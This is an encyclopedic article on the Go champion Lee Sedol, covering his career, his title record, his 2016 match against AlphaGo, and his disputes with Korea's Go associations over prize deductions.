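# Lee Sedol: Go champion, AlphaGo opponent and public figure

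## Professional Go in Korea and Lee's rise to 9-dan

Lee Sedol (born 2 March 1983) is a South Korean former professional player of Go, a board game called baduk in Korean. He turned professional at 12 and won 18 international titles by the usual count. In March 2016 he lost a five-game match in Seoul 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind. He retired in November 2019. Accounts of his career differ on how strong he was at his best, who was right in his long quarrel with the Korean Go authorities, and why he retired.

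The English-language Korean press often spells his name Lee Se-dol, and Japanese reports from the 2000s use Yi Se-tol, which follows an older romanization of Korean. Fans call him Ssen-dol, "the strong stone".

### The game and its ranks

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19 by 19 grid, with Black going first. Stones do not move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. Each stone needs at least one liberty, which is an empty point next to it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. A chain with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. Stones that cannot be saved are called dead, even while they are still on the board.

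The player with more territory at the end wins. Korean scoring counts prisoners as territory, as Asia Business Daily notes, but Chinese scoring does not. Many professional games end before scoring because the player who is behind resigns.

The ko rule also matters for Lee's games. A ko is a position where the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever, so the rules forbid immediate recapture. A player who wants the stone back must first play elsewhere, preferably making a threat so large that the opponent has to answer it. A ko fight therefore depends on who has the bigger threats, and it can change the position across the whole board.

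Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives bonus points called komi, usually including a half point to rule out draws. Nobody can derive the right number from the rules, so organisers adjust it by experience. Japan moved to a komi of 6.5 points in November 2002. According to *History of Topics 2003* (2003), a news log from the Nihon Ki-in, the main Japanese professional body, Black won 51.85 per cent of games in the five years before the change and 51.6 per cent of the first 688 games after it. That sample is too small to detect a shift of one or two percentage points, as noted in the log. When two players differ in strength, the weaker one can also put handicap stones on the board before play begins.

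Professional Go players hold a dan rank, from 1-dan at entry to 9-dan at the top. The Korean nickname for 9-dan means roughly "entering the divine". Because rank reflects a player's achievements, it can lag far behind their ability, and Lee's lagged behind his by years.

### How professionals live, and who governs them

Koreans become professional Go players by winning one of the few places offered in qualifying tournaments. Han (2025) reported in *‘9 Years, 6 Months’* that in December 2025, 55 trainees under 12 played four rounds over nearly two weeks for two places. Korea had 456 professionals at the time.

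Professionals earn most of their income from tournaments sponsored by companies and newspapers, and their earnings are very uneven. The winner of the 2003 LG Cup, an international event sponsored by a Korean electronics group, took 250 million won (about $210,000 at the time), and the loser of the final took 80 million. The Korea Baduk Association put Lee's career prize money at nearly 9.8 billion won, according to press reports on his retirement that 여 (2019), a reporter for the Korean outlet My Daily, collected. Team leagues are the other large source of income. In China, four-player teams represent different regions, and local loyalty attracts sponsors, whose money lets the teams hire players from outside. The Nihon Ki-in log describes Korean players as much sought after. Lee Chang-ho, the dominant player of the 1990s, and the older Cho Hun-hyun both played in China in 2002, and Lee Sedol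 later captained the team from Guizhou.

Two organisations run Korea's professional Go economy, and English-language reports tend to confuse them. The Korea Baduk Association (Hanguk Kiwon in Korean) is the governing body. It "oversees Go professionals in South Korea", according to a Yonhap report quoted in the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). It holds the qualifying tournaments, awards the dan ranks and decides who may enter its events.

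Professional players have their own association, whose members elect its president for a two-year term. In one election reported by Trinks, who teaches in the Go studies department at Myongji University, Han Jong-jin won 168 votes, or 57 per cent. He promised more tournaments, new sponsors and a solution to the problem of retirement pay, which are typical concerns of professionals who don't win big prizes. The association drew its money from members' winnings, keeping 3 to 5 per cent for a reserve fund. Lee fought over that deduction and over the 5 per cent of his Chinese league earnings that, according to The Korea Times (2009), the Korea Baduk Association wanted from him.

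### From Bigeumdo to the first titles

Lee grew up on Bigeumdo, an island in Sinan County off the south-western coast. His father, Lee Su-o, taught him Go when he was five. An older brother, Lee Sang-hoon, also became a professional, reached 9-dan, and later acted as his manager.

Lee left the island to study in Seoul at the school of Kweon Kab-yong, a professional since 1975 who had begun teaching in 1989. Go writers often compare the school with that of Kitani Minoru, whose pupils filled the top ranks in Japan a generation earlier. Kweon also taught Choi Cheol-han, Won Seong-jin, Kim Jiseok and Park Junghwan, who all became leading players.

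Lee came through the 71st qualifying tournament together with Cho Han-seung and became a 1-dan professional on 2 July 1995, aged 12 years and 4 months. He is at best the sixth-youngest professional in Korean history, although biographies usually call him the fifth-youngest. They place him behind Cho Hun-hyun (9 years 7 months), Lee Chang-ho (11 years 1 month), Cho Hye-yeon (11 years 10 months) and his schoolmate Choi Cheol-han, who was only two months younger when he qualified. In December 2025 Yu Ha-jun qualified at 9 years and 6 months, breaking the record Cho Hun-hyun had held for 63 years. Lee may well rank lower than sixth. Han describes the third edition of a qualifier open only to children under 12, and each edition can produce new professionals younger than Lee was.

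Lee turned professional young but rose slowly at first, reaching 2-dan in January 1998 and 3-dan in January 2000. One year-by-year count of his games lists one loss for 1997, one for 1998 and nothing for 1999. He certainly played more, and the gaps mostly exist because few people kept records of an obscure teenager's games. But they are also consistent with him not yet reaching the tournament stages that people write about.

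Then came 2000. Lee won 32 games in a row, finished the year with 76 wins, the most of any Korean professional, and in December took his first two titles, the Chunwon and the Baedalwang, one straight after the other. The Korean Go world named him its player of the year at 17. (The same count that is so thin for the 1990s credits him with only 30 wins in 2000, which is hard to square with a streak of 32; the figure of 76 in the reports that 여 collected is much the more credible.)

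He remained a 3-dan for more than two more years, although his results were far better than his rank suggested. In May 2001 he played Lee Chang-ho, a 9-dan, in the final of the LG Cup. He lost the fourth and fifth games, according to Go4Go, an online archive of professional play, so he had been one win from the title. In August 2002 he won the Fujitsu Cup in Japan, beating Yoo Chang-hyuk by half a point, the smallest possible margin. No one ranked so low had won a world title before, but the win did not earn him a promotion.

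### The promotions of 2003

Seven months later, another world title raised him three grades at once. The final of the seventh LG Cup was a rematch with Lee Chang-ho, the strongest player in the world, who by then had 18 world titles and was described in the Japanese log as "almost invincible". Lee Sedol won the first game on 25 February with Black, in 149 moves. Two days later Lee Chang-ho won the second, also with Black and in 149 moves. The final then paused for almost a month. During the break Lee Sedol turned 20, and on 22 March he beat Lee Chang-ho by 1.5 points in the semi-final of a Korean tournament, the KT Cup. When the LG Cup final resumed, he won a long third game on 25 March and the fourth on 27 March, with White and by 7.5 points. He took the final 3–1, with his third win over Lee Chang-ho in six days.

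On 28 March the Korea Baduk Association promoted him from 3-dan to 6-dan. In the KT Cup final against Yoo Chang-hyuk, he won the first game and lost the other two, the last of them on 3 May by 3.5 points, according to Go4Go. Finishing as runner-up was enough for promotion to 7-dan on 6 May.

Lee completed his rise to 9-dan by winning the final of the 16th Fujitsu Cup in Tokyo. He had reached it by beating Yoda Norimoto, Japan's main hope, by half a point. His opponent on 7 July was Song Tae-kon, aged 16, who had knocked out Lee Chang-ho in the other semi-final. They were the youngest pair of Fujitsu finalists to date. Two ko fights decided the game. Lee took the lead in them by killing a group of Song's stones, and Song resigned after 204 moves. Lee had 47 of his 180 minutes left, and Song had four. Lee told the press that he wanted to win every world championship and have everyone recognise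 him as number one. The Association promoted him to 9-dan effective from the day of the final, 101 days after his promotion from 3-dan.

The jumps came from a new rule. Under the older system, professionals rose one grade at a time through a separate promotion tournament, whatever they won elsewhere. From 2003 the Association promoted players based on their results in ordinary competition. Judging by Lee's promotions, a world title brought three grades and second place in a domestic event brought one. His second world title that year brought only two because 9-dan is the highest grade.

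Did Lee help to bring the rule in? The Korean press thought so. The newspaper Hankyoreh, in an article that 여 reprinted, wrote that in 1999 Lee announced he would no longer enter the promotion tournament, and that the Association eventually gave in and changed the system. Another report in the same collection says that he led the way to the tournament's abolition. His rank history supports the boycott, since a player who spends three years at 3-dan, and wins a world title in that time, has plainly not been climbing the ladder of promotion games. (Hankyoreh has him a 3-dan at the time of the announcement, although he reached that rank only in January 2000, so either the year or the grade is slightly off.)

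The case for giving Lee all the credit is weaker. Both articles date from his retirement, when it was natural to portray him as a rebel who had changed the institution. Japan also scrapped its own promotion tournament at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to him. The Nihon Ki-in explained that the public took no interest in the games and that they paid badly, so strong players had stopped entering. It gave the example of Ryu Shikun, one of the ten best players in Japan, who was still a 7-dan because he no longer entered. When the Nihon Ki-in reported Lee's promotion, it remarked that Korea seemed to have adopted rules similar to Japan's. Promotion tournaments were probably failing in both countries, with Lee the most embarrassing case in Korea, and he probably hastened a change that was coming anyway.

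The Nihon Ki-in also announced that Lee, at 20, was the youngest 9-dan in the history of Go. Cho U became the youngest in Japan that same week at 23. Park Junghwan, from the same school in Seoul, has since broken Lee's record and is now the youngest Korean to reach the rank. The record was not quite a like-for-like comparison with earlier players, because the promotion rule dated only from 2003. Lee Chang-ho won his first world title in 1992 at 16, and would very likely have become a 9-dan in his teens if the rule had been in force then.

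### The broken ladder

In its log of an earlier round of the Fujitsu Cup, the Nihon Ki-in called Lee "a very sharp, aggressive player". Lee has described his opening play as very weak, and his games tended to be decided by fighting in the middle game. The best-known example is from 23 April 2003, between the second and third games of the KT Cup final, when Lee played Black against Hong Chang-sik, a 4-dan, in a minor Korean event called the KAT Cup.

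It involves a ladder, one of the first things a beginner learns. The attacker puts a chain in atari. The defender extends it by one stone, which gives it two liberties. The attacker fills one, putting the chain back in atari, and the defender extends again. The two sides zigzag diagonally across the board until the chain runs into the edge, where it can't gain new liberties, and the attacker captures the whole chain. Because nearly every move is forced, even amateurs can read a ladder fifty moves ahead.

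If the defender already has a stone near the path, the running chain can connect to it and escape. The ladder is then "broken". Playing it out is normally a disaster for the attacker and, between professionals, should decide the game immediately. The attacker is left with weak stones scattered along both sides of a chain that is now safe, and the defender can capture them with moves that put two in atari at once.

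Lee played out a ladder anyway. Hong had a stone in its path in the lower right, and Lee drove the white chain from the upper left straight towards it, with eleven ataris in a row from move 75 to move 95. Each time, Hong had only one way to save the chain. Lee was after a second white group in the lower right, and had placed a stone against it two moves before the chase began. His last atari threatened the chain and also took a liberty from this second group. Hong had to save the chain, so Lee used move 97 to reduce the second group to its last liberty. A black stone left over from the ladder blocked its escape.

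The chain escaped, but other white stones were captured. They had been cutting off some black stones in the corner that looked dead, and their capture brought those black stones back to life. Hong played on for a long time and resigned at move 211. The game ranks first by views on Go4Go, with 42,165, about two and a half times as many as the game in second place.

In a 2019 interview, Lee played down the role of calculation in his Go, saying that he played by feel because the possibilities multiply too quickly for anyone to read a game to its end. A ladder is the exception, because the defender has no choice of moves. Lee's ladder in April 2003 took imagination because he had to consider what else the stones could achieve in a sequence that every beginner learns to avoid.

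## How strong he was, against people and against AlphaGo

### Fourteen titles or eighteen

Lee won either 14 or 18 international titles, depending on whether the Asian TV Cup counts. When he retired, the Yonhap news agency gave the total as 18, in a report quoted by American Go E-Journal. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, The Korea Herald, 2026) lists 14 major titles. The Asian TV Cup is a small event of fast televised games, which he won in 2007, 2008, 2014 and 2015. Go associations generally call a tournament a major only if it has at least 16 players and a prize above $150,000, which excludes the Asian TV Cup.

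| Tournament | Lee Sedol | Lee Chang-ho |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Cup | 4 | 3 |
| Fujitsu Cup | 3 | 2 |
| LG Cup | 2 | 4 |
| World Oza | 2 | 1 |
| BC Card Cup | 2 | 0 |
| Chunlan Cup | 1 | 2 |
| Tong Yang Cup | 0 | 4 |
| Ing Cup | 0 | 1 |
| **Majors** | **14** | **17** |
| Asian TV Cup | 4 | 3 |
| Zhonghuan Cup | 0 | 1 |
| **All international titles** | **18** | **21** |

Lee Chang-ho leads Lee Sedol by three on either count. Seoul Shinmun's *40년 돌부처, 세계 바둑 첫 2000승* (2026) also lists 17 majors for him. The 18 world titles he had won by the end of March 2003 include three Asian TV Cups, so they belong to the wider count.

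Part of Lee Chang-ho's lead comes from being eight years older. He won the Tong Yang Cup four times between 1992 and 1998, and the event ended before Lee Sedol was strong enough to compete for it. Lee Sedol had a similar but smaller advantage in the BC Card Cup, which began in 2009, when Lee Chang-ho was past his best. Without those two tournaments, Lee Chang-ho leads 13–12.

Lists disagree about some of the years because finals often ran into January. Lee's second World Oza, for example, was the 2006 edition, but the Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2007* (2007) includes the final, using the sponsors' name for the tournament, the Toyota & Denso Cup.

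His career total is usually given as 50, which combines the 18 international titles with 32 others that Yonhap called domestic. The most detailed breakdown available splits those 32 into 30 Korean titles and two from smaller international events, the China–Korea New Pro Wang in 2002 and the World Meijin in 2018. One of the 30 looks like a duplicate. The breakdown lists both a Baedalwang and a Paedal Cup for 2000, but Baedal and Paedal are romanizations of the same Korean word, and Lee Chang-ho won the two events in the same four years. If they are the same tournament, either the total is 49 or the breakdown omits another title.

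### The best player of his time, or one of several

Lee can be seen as the world's leading player in the later 2000s, or as one of a closely matched group with Lee Chang-ho and two Chinese players, Gu Li and Kong Jie. In August 2010, emeraldemon (2010) gave Lee Sedol 30 points, Lee Chang-ho 29, Gu Li 25 and Kong Jie 20 in *Best Players in the World*, a thread on a Go forum. These scores roughly fit the second view.

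Lee Sedol was clearly the top player in Korea. By December 2008 he had led the Korean ranking for 14 months in a row, and Korean Go journalists voted this the top Go story of the year, according to the blog post *2008 Top 10 Baduk News In Korea* (2009). In June 2010 the Korea Baduk Association gave him 9732 points and Lee Chang-ho 9598, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol 9P Tops Korean Top 10 Rankings* (2010). The next two players were within 18 points of Lee Chang-ho.

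With a lead of 134 points, Lee could expect to win about 60 per cent of his games against Lee Chang-ho. The ranking adapts the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. According to the Association's explanation, which forum users quoted in the thread *World ranking by Dr Bae Taeil*, its members' ratings ran from about 7000 to 9750, a range of about seven times the standard deviation of a player's performance. One standard deviation is therefore about 393 points. The standard deviation of the difference between two players' performances is √2 times as large, about 556 points, and a lead of 134 points is 0.24 of that.

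A worldwide rating gives nearly the same result. Rémi Coulom, a programmer who runs the website Go Ratings, calculates Elo ratings from professional game records. He rated Lee Sedol at 3583 in December 2008 and Lee Chang-ho at 3512 a month later, and a lead of 71 points also means winning 60 per cent of games. Lee Sedol never dominated as much as Lee Chang-ho did in 1996, when Coulom found him 156 points ahead of the second-best player in the world, which means winning 71 per cent. Lee Chang-ho also won nine of the 20 majors that finished between 1996 and 2000, while Lee Sedol won seven of the 25 that finished between 2007 and 2011, and Gu Li won six.

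Lee's yearly records were good, and 2010 was outstanding. In 2007 he won 81 games and lost 23 (78 per cent). These figures come from game databases, but *Lee Sedol Takes First Game in Kuksu Defense* (American Go E-Journal, 2008) supports the 81 wins, since it reports that Mok Jinseok led Korea that year with 93, 12 more than Lee. In 2010, when he returned from a leave of absence, Lee won 74 and lost 14 (84 per cent). The best rate among Korea's most active players in 2009 was Kim Jiseok's 78 per cent, according to *Gu Li Winningest Pro In '09* (Cobb, 2010).

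The databases together record 980 wins and 437 losses over Lee Sedol's career, a win rate of 69 per cent. They lack 46 of his wins from 2000 alone, so his true number of wins is above 1,000. Lee Chang-ho, who is still playing, reached 2,000 wins against 830 losses in October 2026, Seoul Shinmun reported. His win rate is 71 per cent over 40 years, including a long decline.

### Lee Chang-ho, Gu Li and Kong Jie

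Lee Sedol usually lost to Lee Chang-ho in finals until Lee Chang-ho was in his mid-thirties. Tournament records show at least nine finals or title matches between them. Lee Chang-ho won six of the first seven, up to the KBS Cup of 2009, losing only the LG Cup of 2003. Lee Sedol won the last two, in 2010 and 2011. He clinched the second, the Olleh Cup, with a half-point win on 22 December 2011.

By then Lee Sedol had long since overtaken Lee Chang-ho. Lee Chang-ho won his last major in March 2005, at 29. In 2007 Lee Sedol took the Myungin, a Korean title that Lee Chang-ho had held for 12 of the previous 13 years, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Takes 2-1 Lead In Myeongin* (2008). Lee Chang-ho still won plenty of games and was second in Korea to Lee Sedol in 2008, but he was losing the major finals he reached, including three in a row in the Fujitsu Cup.

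Gu Li has a much better claim to have been Lee's equal. The two were born a month apart and turned professional in the same year. In November 2008 Lee held four international titles, while Gu held two international and five Chinese titles, according to American Go E-Journal (2008). Cobb noted that Lee won more international games that year, but Gu won a higher share of his, 82 per cent against 75. Gu beat Lee in the final of the LG Cup in February 2009. Lee beat Gu in the finals of the BC Card Cup in 2011 and the Samsung Cup in 2012. The 2012 Samsung Cup was Lee's last major title.

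Kong Jie was a rival for a shorter time. He won three majors in under seven months, from December 2009 to July 2010, and never won another. Lee was on leave when Kong won the first, but he was back for the third, the Fujitsu Cup, and lost to Kong in the final.

In 2014 Lee and Gu played a ten-game match, an old format known by its Japanese name, jubango. They played on the last Sunday of each month, and the first to win six games would take the match and 5 million yuan. Lee won 6–2. Eight games are too few to settle which of them was stronger, though the result is often treated as if it did. If two players are equal, one of them will win by 6–2 or better about 29 per cent of the time. Over their careers Lee and Gu have each won 24 games against the other, with one game that had no result, so Gu leads 22–18 outside the match.

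Together, these figures put Lee first in the world from about 2007 to 2011, narrowly ahead of Gu Li. The comparison is a little unfair to Lee, because Gu and Kong could win events that he missed during his half-year away in 2009.

Lee's decline as a contender for world titles began before AlphaGo. He won only 58 per cent of his games in 2013. A world ranking that circulated around 2015 had him sixth, with Park Junghwan first and Ke Jie of China second. Ke, who was 18, beat Lee 3–2 in the final of the second Mlily Cup, another major, which ended on 5 January 2016. It was Ke's third major in a year, while Lee had not won one for three years.

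### The match with AlphaGo

Two months later Lee played AlphaGo. In October 2015 the program had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0. Earlier programs had beaten 9-dan players only with a head start of four or five stones. Lee said he had accepted the challenge within five minutes, and predicted he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. He assumed the program had improved since October but said four or five months "isn't enough time to challenge me". He also told the broadcaster JTBC that even a 4–1 win might let DeepMind claim the real victory.

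The forecast was more reasonable at the time than it looks now. Go experts had found mistakes in AlphaGo's games against Fan, and nobody outside DeepMind knew how much it had improved since then. Jonathan Schaeffer, a Canadian AI specialist, also expected Lee to win. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were equal.

AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. DeepMind first trained it to imitate strong players, using about 30 million moves from 160,000 games on an internet server. It then played huge numbers of games against copies of itself, and the training made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. During a game, the networks identified plausible moves and estimated the chance of winning from the positions that followed. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search to explore the promising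 lines further and spent little time on the rest.

AlphaGo chose moves that gave it the highest chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would take a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. So when it was ahead, some of its moves looked slack to professionals.

The match took place at a hotel in Seoul under Chinese rules, with a komi of 7.5 points. Each side had two hours, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur, placed the program's stones on the board. Every game ended in resignation. The winner's prize was $1 million, which DeepMind said it would give to charity. Lee received $150,000 for playing and another $20,000 for the game he won.

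| Game | Date (March 2016) | Lee's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Black | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 | White | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 | Black | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 | White | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | Black | AlphaGo | 280 |

In game one Lee tried an odd early move, apparently to test the program, and fell behind. He fought back in the middle of the game, but AlphaGo's move 102 shook him, and he thought for more than ten minutes before answering it. David Ormerod, who reviewed the match for the website Go Game Guru, named Lee's move 129 as the one that lost the game.

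AlphaGo played its most famous move, Black 37, in game two. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, further from the edge than most professionals would have considered. Lee took an unusually long time to reply. An thought Lee's reply was excellent and believed the lead changed hands several times, but Lee said he had never felt ahead.

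In game three Lee attacked from the start, which suited his style, and AlphaGo defended its weak group without trouble. Near the end he started a complicated ko fight. The first two games had no ko fights, and some observers wondered whether AlphaGo could handle one. It handled this one well enough to play a move elsewhere on the board during the fight. Lee lost the game and with it the match. An and Ormerod concluded that AlphaGo was stronger than any known human player.

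### Move 78

Lee changed his approach in game four. AlphaGo was very good at protecting a small lead, so he aimed for a game that would be decided by one big fight. The first 11 moves repeated game two. Lee then took solid territory along the edges and in the corners, leaving AlphaGo a large sphere of influence at the top and in the centre, which he later invaded. By move 76 the fight was going badly for him, and commentators thought he was losing.

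At move 78 Lee played a wedge, placing a white stone on the one empty point between two black stones in the centre. It threatened to cut the black stones apart and made the position much more complicated. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent. That estimate collapsed only at move 87. The program then played a run of very poor moves until move 101, and Lee was ahead by move 92. DeepMind had set AlphaGo to resign when its estimate fell below 20 per cent, and it resigned after move 180.

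Lee said he would not exchange the win "for anything in the world". The rules called for a random choice of colours in game five, but he asked to play Black. He said that he had just won with White and that a win with Black would be worth more. He also thought the program was stronger with White, so he was choosing the harder task. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, agreed to the request.

The last game was close. Between moves 48 and 58, AlphaGo mishandled the lower right and gave Lee the lead. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan commentating on the game, suspected that it had missed a standard sequence, one that people learn as a pattern but that is long and hard to calculate from scratch. Ormerod thought Lee then played too cautiously. AlphaGo was level again by move 90 and won after 280 moves. Lee said "I failed" and added that he never wanted to play this kind of match again.

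### Brilliance, a flaw or luck

Gu Li called move 78 a "divine move" and said he had not seen it coming, and An called the game a masterpiece. Ormerod attributed the win more to a weakness in the program. He believed the search had discarded the decisive line because it looked unpromising, a known problem with Monte Carlo tree search. This was an informed guess, made before DeepMind had published any analysis, but it fits the delay between the move and the fall in the program's estimate. Lee gave the most modest explanation. Kim reported in *Lee Sedol* that Lee said on a television show in June 2020 that he had won one game because luck was on his side.

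Lee's wedge won because AlphaGo answered it with a mistake at move 79, and a stronger opponent might have survived. But Lee still had to find a move that Gu Li had missed, with the match already lost and his position getting worse. He had also shown good judgement in steering the game towards the sort of position where one overlooked move could decide it, even if he could not have known where the program's blind spot was.

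Luck may also have played a part in Lee's win in game four. He had tested AlphaGo in every game, and most of his tests, including the moves just before move 78, had produced no error. A program that wins 95 per cent of its games against an opponent still has about a 23 per cent chance of losing at least one game in a five-game match, so one win cannot show that Lee was near the program's level. Game five, played two days later, is better evidence that AlphaGo had real weaknesses, because it went wrong again in a different kind of position. That game is also evidence of the program's strength, since Lee took the lead and still lost.

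The match is very weak evidence of how strong Lee was compared with other people, because no other leading professional played that version of AlphaGo under the same conditions. Ke Jie, who had beaten Lee shortly before the match, lost 3–0 in May 2017 to a later and stronger version. Lee's results against human players are a better guide. He won the Myungin a few weeks before the AlphaGo match, and the Maxim Cup and the KBS Cup in the same year, so he was still among the best in Korea at 33. But he never reached another major final. In 2018 he won the World Meijin, his last title, and lost 36 of his 89 recorded games that year.

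## The disputes with the Korean Go authorities

Lee missed the second half of 2009 because of a dispute with the Korea Baduk Association. In 2016 he resigned from the players' association, and a court case over the money it had deducted was still unresolved when he retired.

### The leave of 2009

By spring 2009 Lee, then Korea's top player, was skipping the opening and awards ceremonies of Korean tournaments. He was also arguing with the Korea Baduk Association about its share of prizes won abroad, including the 5 per cent it wanted from his Chinese league earnings. In May he refused to play in the Korean Baduk League, the country's largest, although he still planned to play in the Chinese league. According to the Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2009* (2009), the refusal worsened the dispute, and the players' association came under pressure to punish him.

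Accounts differ on how far the effort to punish Lee went. In mid-June the Nihon Ki-in wrote that nobody had yet taken a concrete step. According to one of the retirement reports that 여 collected, Lee's fellow players resolved to discipline him; according to another, the Korea Baduk Association was preparing to do so. All three accounts can be true, since a vote by the players would not itself have been a sanction.

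Lee acted first, announcing an 18-month leave from 1 July 2009 to 31 December 2010. On the eve of his Fujitsu Cup quarter-final on 6 June, he told a party for the players that it might be his final game. He lost to Chang Hao of China, but played again six days later, losing the final of the Asian TV Cup to Kong Jie. The Korea Baduk Association tried to change his mind, but he refused to talk and handed in formal notice. In a November 2019 interview, he said that he had also considered moving to Japan and joining the Nihon Ki-in, but had dropped the idea because he would have had to give up his Korean nationality.

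The Korea Baduk Association had a good case on the ceremonies and the league. Sponsors pay for Korean tournaments and can reasonably expect the winner to turn up, and a national league loses much of its appeal if its country's best player prefers a foreign one. Its claim to a share of foreign prizes is harder to judge. The Association neither ran the Chinese league nor found its sponsors, but it ran many of the tournaments where Lee had built the reputation that Chinese teams were paying for. The Nihon Ki-in, which is itself a professional Go association and so was not a neutral observer, pointed out that such associations get much of their revenue from these deductions.

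Lee returned in January 2010, almost a year early, in time for the second BC Card Cup in Seoul, where he was one of 11 seeded players. On 31 January he won his second-round game by half a point. The Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2010* (2010) attributes his early return to a change of mind and mentions no terms, so it is unclear whether the Korea Baduk Association made concessions on the prize money.

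The Association did not give way on the rest. According to Hankyoreh, Lee's behaviour led it to make the Korean Baduk League compulsory for the ten highest-ranked players. It also required players to attend opening and closing ceremonies and to keep to the scheduled times and venues. Hankyoreh does not date these rules precisely, and it is unclear whether Lee accepted them as a condition of his return. He also missed chances to win titles during his leave. He was the most recent winner of the Myungin, but in December 2009 Lee Chang-ho and Won Seong-jin were playing for the title without him, as Cobb (2009) reported in *Korean Myeongin Title Match Tied At 1-1*.

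### The resignation of 2016

On 17 May 2016, two months after the AlphaGo match, Lee sent the players' association a letter of resignation. His brother Lee Sang-hoon also resigned. A spokesman for the Korea Baduk Association said Lee would be the first professional to leave the players' association in its 50 years, according to *S. Korean Go grandmaster seeks split with pro body*, an AFP report in The Sun.

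Lee objected to having to belong to the players' association to compete, and to the share of his earnings it took. AFP wrote that his letter complained of a 15 per cent deduction, and that members paid between 3 and 15 per cent. Hankyoreh in 2019 and a forum user, trout, in *Lee Sedol's resignation*, both gave the range as 3 to 5 per cent. The rate may have depended on the kind of income, but none of the three explains which rate applied to which income.

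A later figure suggests that the lower rates applied to most of his prizes. After Lee resigned, the Korea Baduk Association kept withholding the deductions from his prize money at the request of the players' association, and by November 2019 it was holding about 32 million won. At 15 per cent, that would mean he had won only about 213 million won in more than three years. At 3 to 5 per cent, it would mean between 640 million and 1.07 billion, which is more plausible for someone still playing dozens of games a year. If AFP reported the 15 per cent rate correctly, it probably applied to a small part of his income or to money the Korea Baduk Association did not handle.

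According to a Korean news report quoted in the forum thread *Lee Sedol Submits Resignation Letter to Korean Pro Go Assn*, Yang Gun, the head of the players' association, said that the association could look into Lee's complaints and that he and Lee had found some common ground. Lee replied that he might withdraw his resignation if the association accepted his demands. Yang also attended the award ceremony for Lee's Maxim Cup win, and the two planned to have dinner. But they cannot have reached a settlement that satisfied Lee, because he was still outside the association three years later.

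### What Lee paid

Lee earned 670 million won in the first half of 2016, more than any other Korean professional, according to Lee Jin-a (2016), in *Lee Se-dol passes Go, collects 670 million won*. That was about 400 million more than Park Junghwan, who led the Korean ranking. It was an unusually rich half-year, with 260 million won from the AlphaGo match, 120 million from the second division of the Chinese league and 108 million for second place in the Mlily Cup. (The AlphaGo figure is higher than the $170,000 usually given for his fees, which was worth about 200 million won.)

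Min reports in *Lee Sedol "Go Prize Money 8 Billion Won... Now It's Much Less"* that the host of a Korean television show in 2020 put Lee's career prize money at 8 billion won. Lee answered that he no longer had that much, having since married and raised a child. The Korea Baduk Association's figure of nearly 9.8 billion won is probably more accurate because it comes from official records.

The table applies each reported rate to all of his income. The rows for 3 and 15 per cent show the least and the most he could have paid, and the career column assumes that the rates never changed.

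| Rate | First half of 2016 (670 million won) | Career (9.8 billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 million | 294 million |
| 5% | 34 million | 490 million |
| 15% | 100 million | 1,470 million |

In return, a member could expect a retirement payment of up to 40 million won, according to The Sun. Three per cent of Lee's career winnings would have been more than seven times that amount, and 5 per cent would have been 12 times. At either rate, he was right that he was subsidising other players.

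### Whether stars owe the rest a subsidy

The players' association had around 300 members and could not have paid for their retirement without large contributions from a few of them. At 5 per cent, a professional who wins 20 million won a year would pay in 1 million, so he would need 40 years to cover his own full retirement payment. Top players have to make up most of the difference because they win most of the money.

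Bill Spight defended this arrangement in the forum thread as a kind of insurance. Young professionals do not know who will become champions, so it is fair for them to agree at the start that the winners will pay for most of the pensions. Without some guarantee, he argued, fewer young people would risk a career in Go. Another user thought that the weaker professionals did most of the teaching and so kept up the supply of new players. A third added that their work maintained public interest in the game, and with it the prize money that players like Lee won.

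Dave Sigaty, who otherwise had little sympathy for Lee, replied that new professionals do not really agree to anything, because they join as children (Lee was 12) and the older players set the terms. Sigaty also rejected the idea that champions owe their training to the generosity of weaker players, since Korean Go schools are businesses and parents pay the fees.

The point about consent is a good one, but the insurance argument still holds. A 12-year-old newcomer has a small chance of becoming a champion and a much larger chance of needing the pension, so the bargain is in his interest even if nobody asks him. The argument does not justify unlimited contributions, however. Another user, macelee, noted that the association capped what a player could receive, and there is no report of a cap on what he paid. A ceiling on contributions would have addressed much of Lee's complaint and still left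 the best players paying far more than anyone else.

One of Lee's supporters in the thread claimed that much of the money the association deducted went to a few people who said they were promoting Go, but gave no figures. AFP described the deductions as going into a reserve for retiring players. Without accounts from the association, it is impossible to tell how much of the money reached retiring players.

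### Whether a members' group can control entry

AFP reported in 2016 that only members of the players' association could compete on the Korean professional circuit, but Lee resigned from it and kept playing.

According to a user's summary in the forum thread, the Korean professional Myungwan Kim had explained why on an American Go Association broadcast. The players' association demanded membership from anyone entering the Korea Baduk Association's tournaments, but the Korea Baduk Association did not. The user concluded that Lee was calling the players' association's bluff. trout likewise described it as a fraternity with no written right to impose rules on players. Lee played official games for three more years, which supports their view.

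The Korea Baduk Association closed this gap in July 2019, soon after new leaders took over. Its board changed the articles so that only members of the players' association could enter its tournaments. According to Hankyoreh, the new rule also made everyone who qualified as a professional a member. Lee played his last official game on 30 July, against Park Yeong-hun. He had said in March that he intended to retire around the end of the year, so the rule shortened his career by only months.

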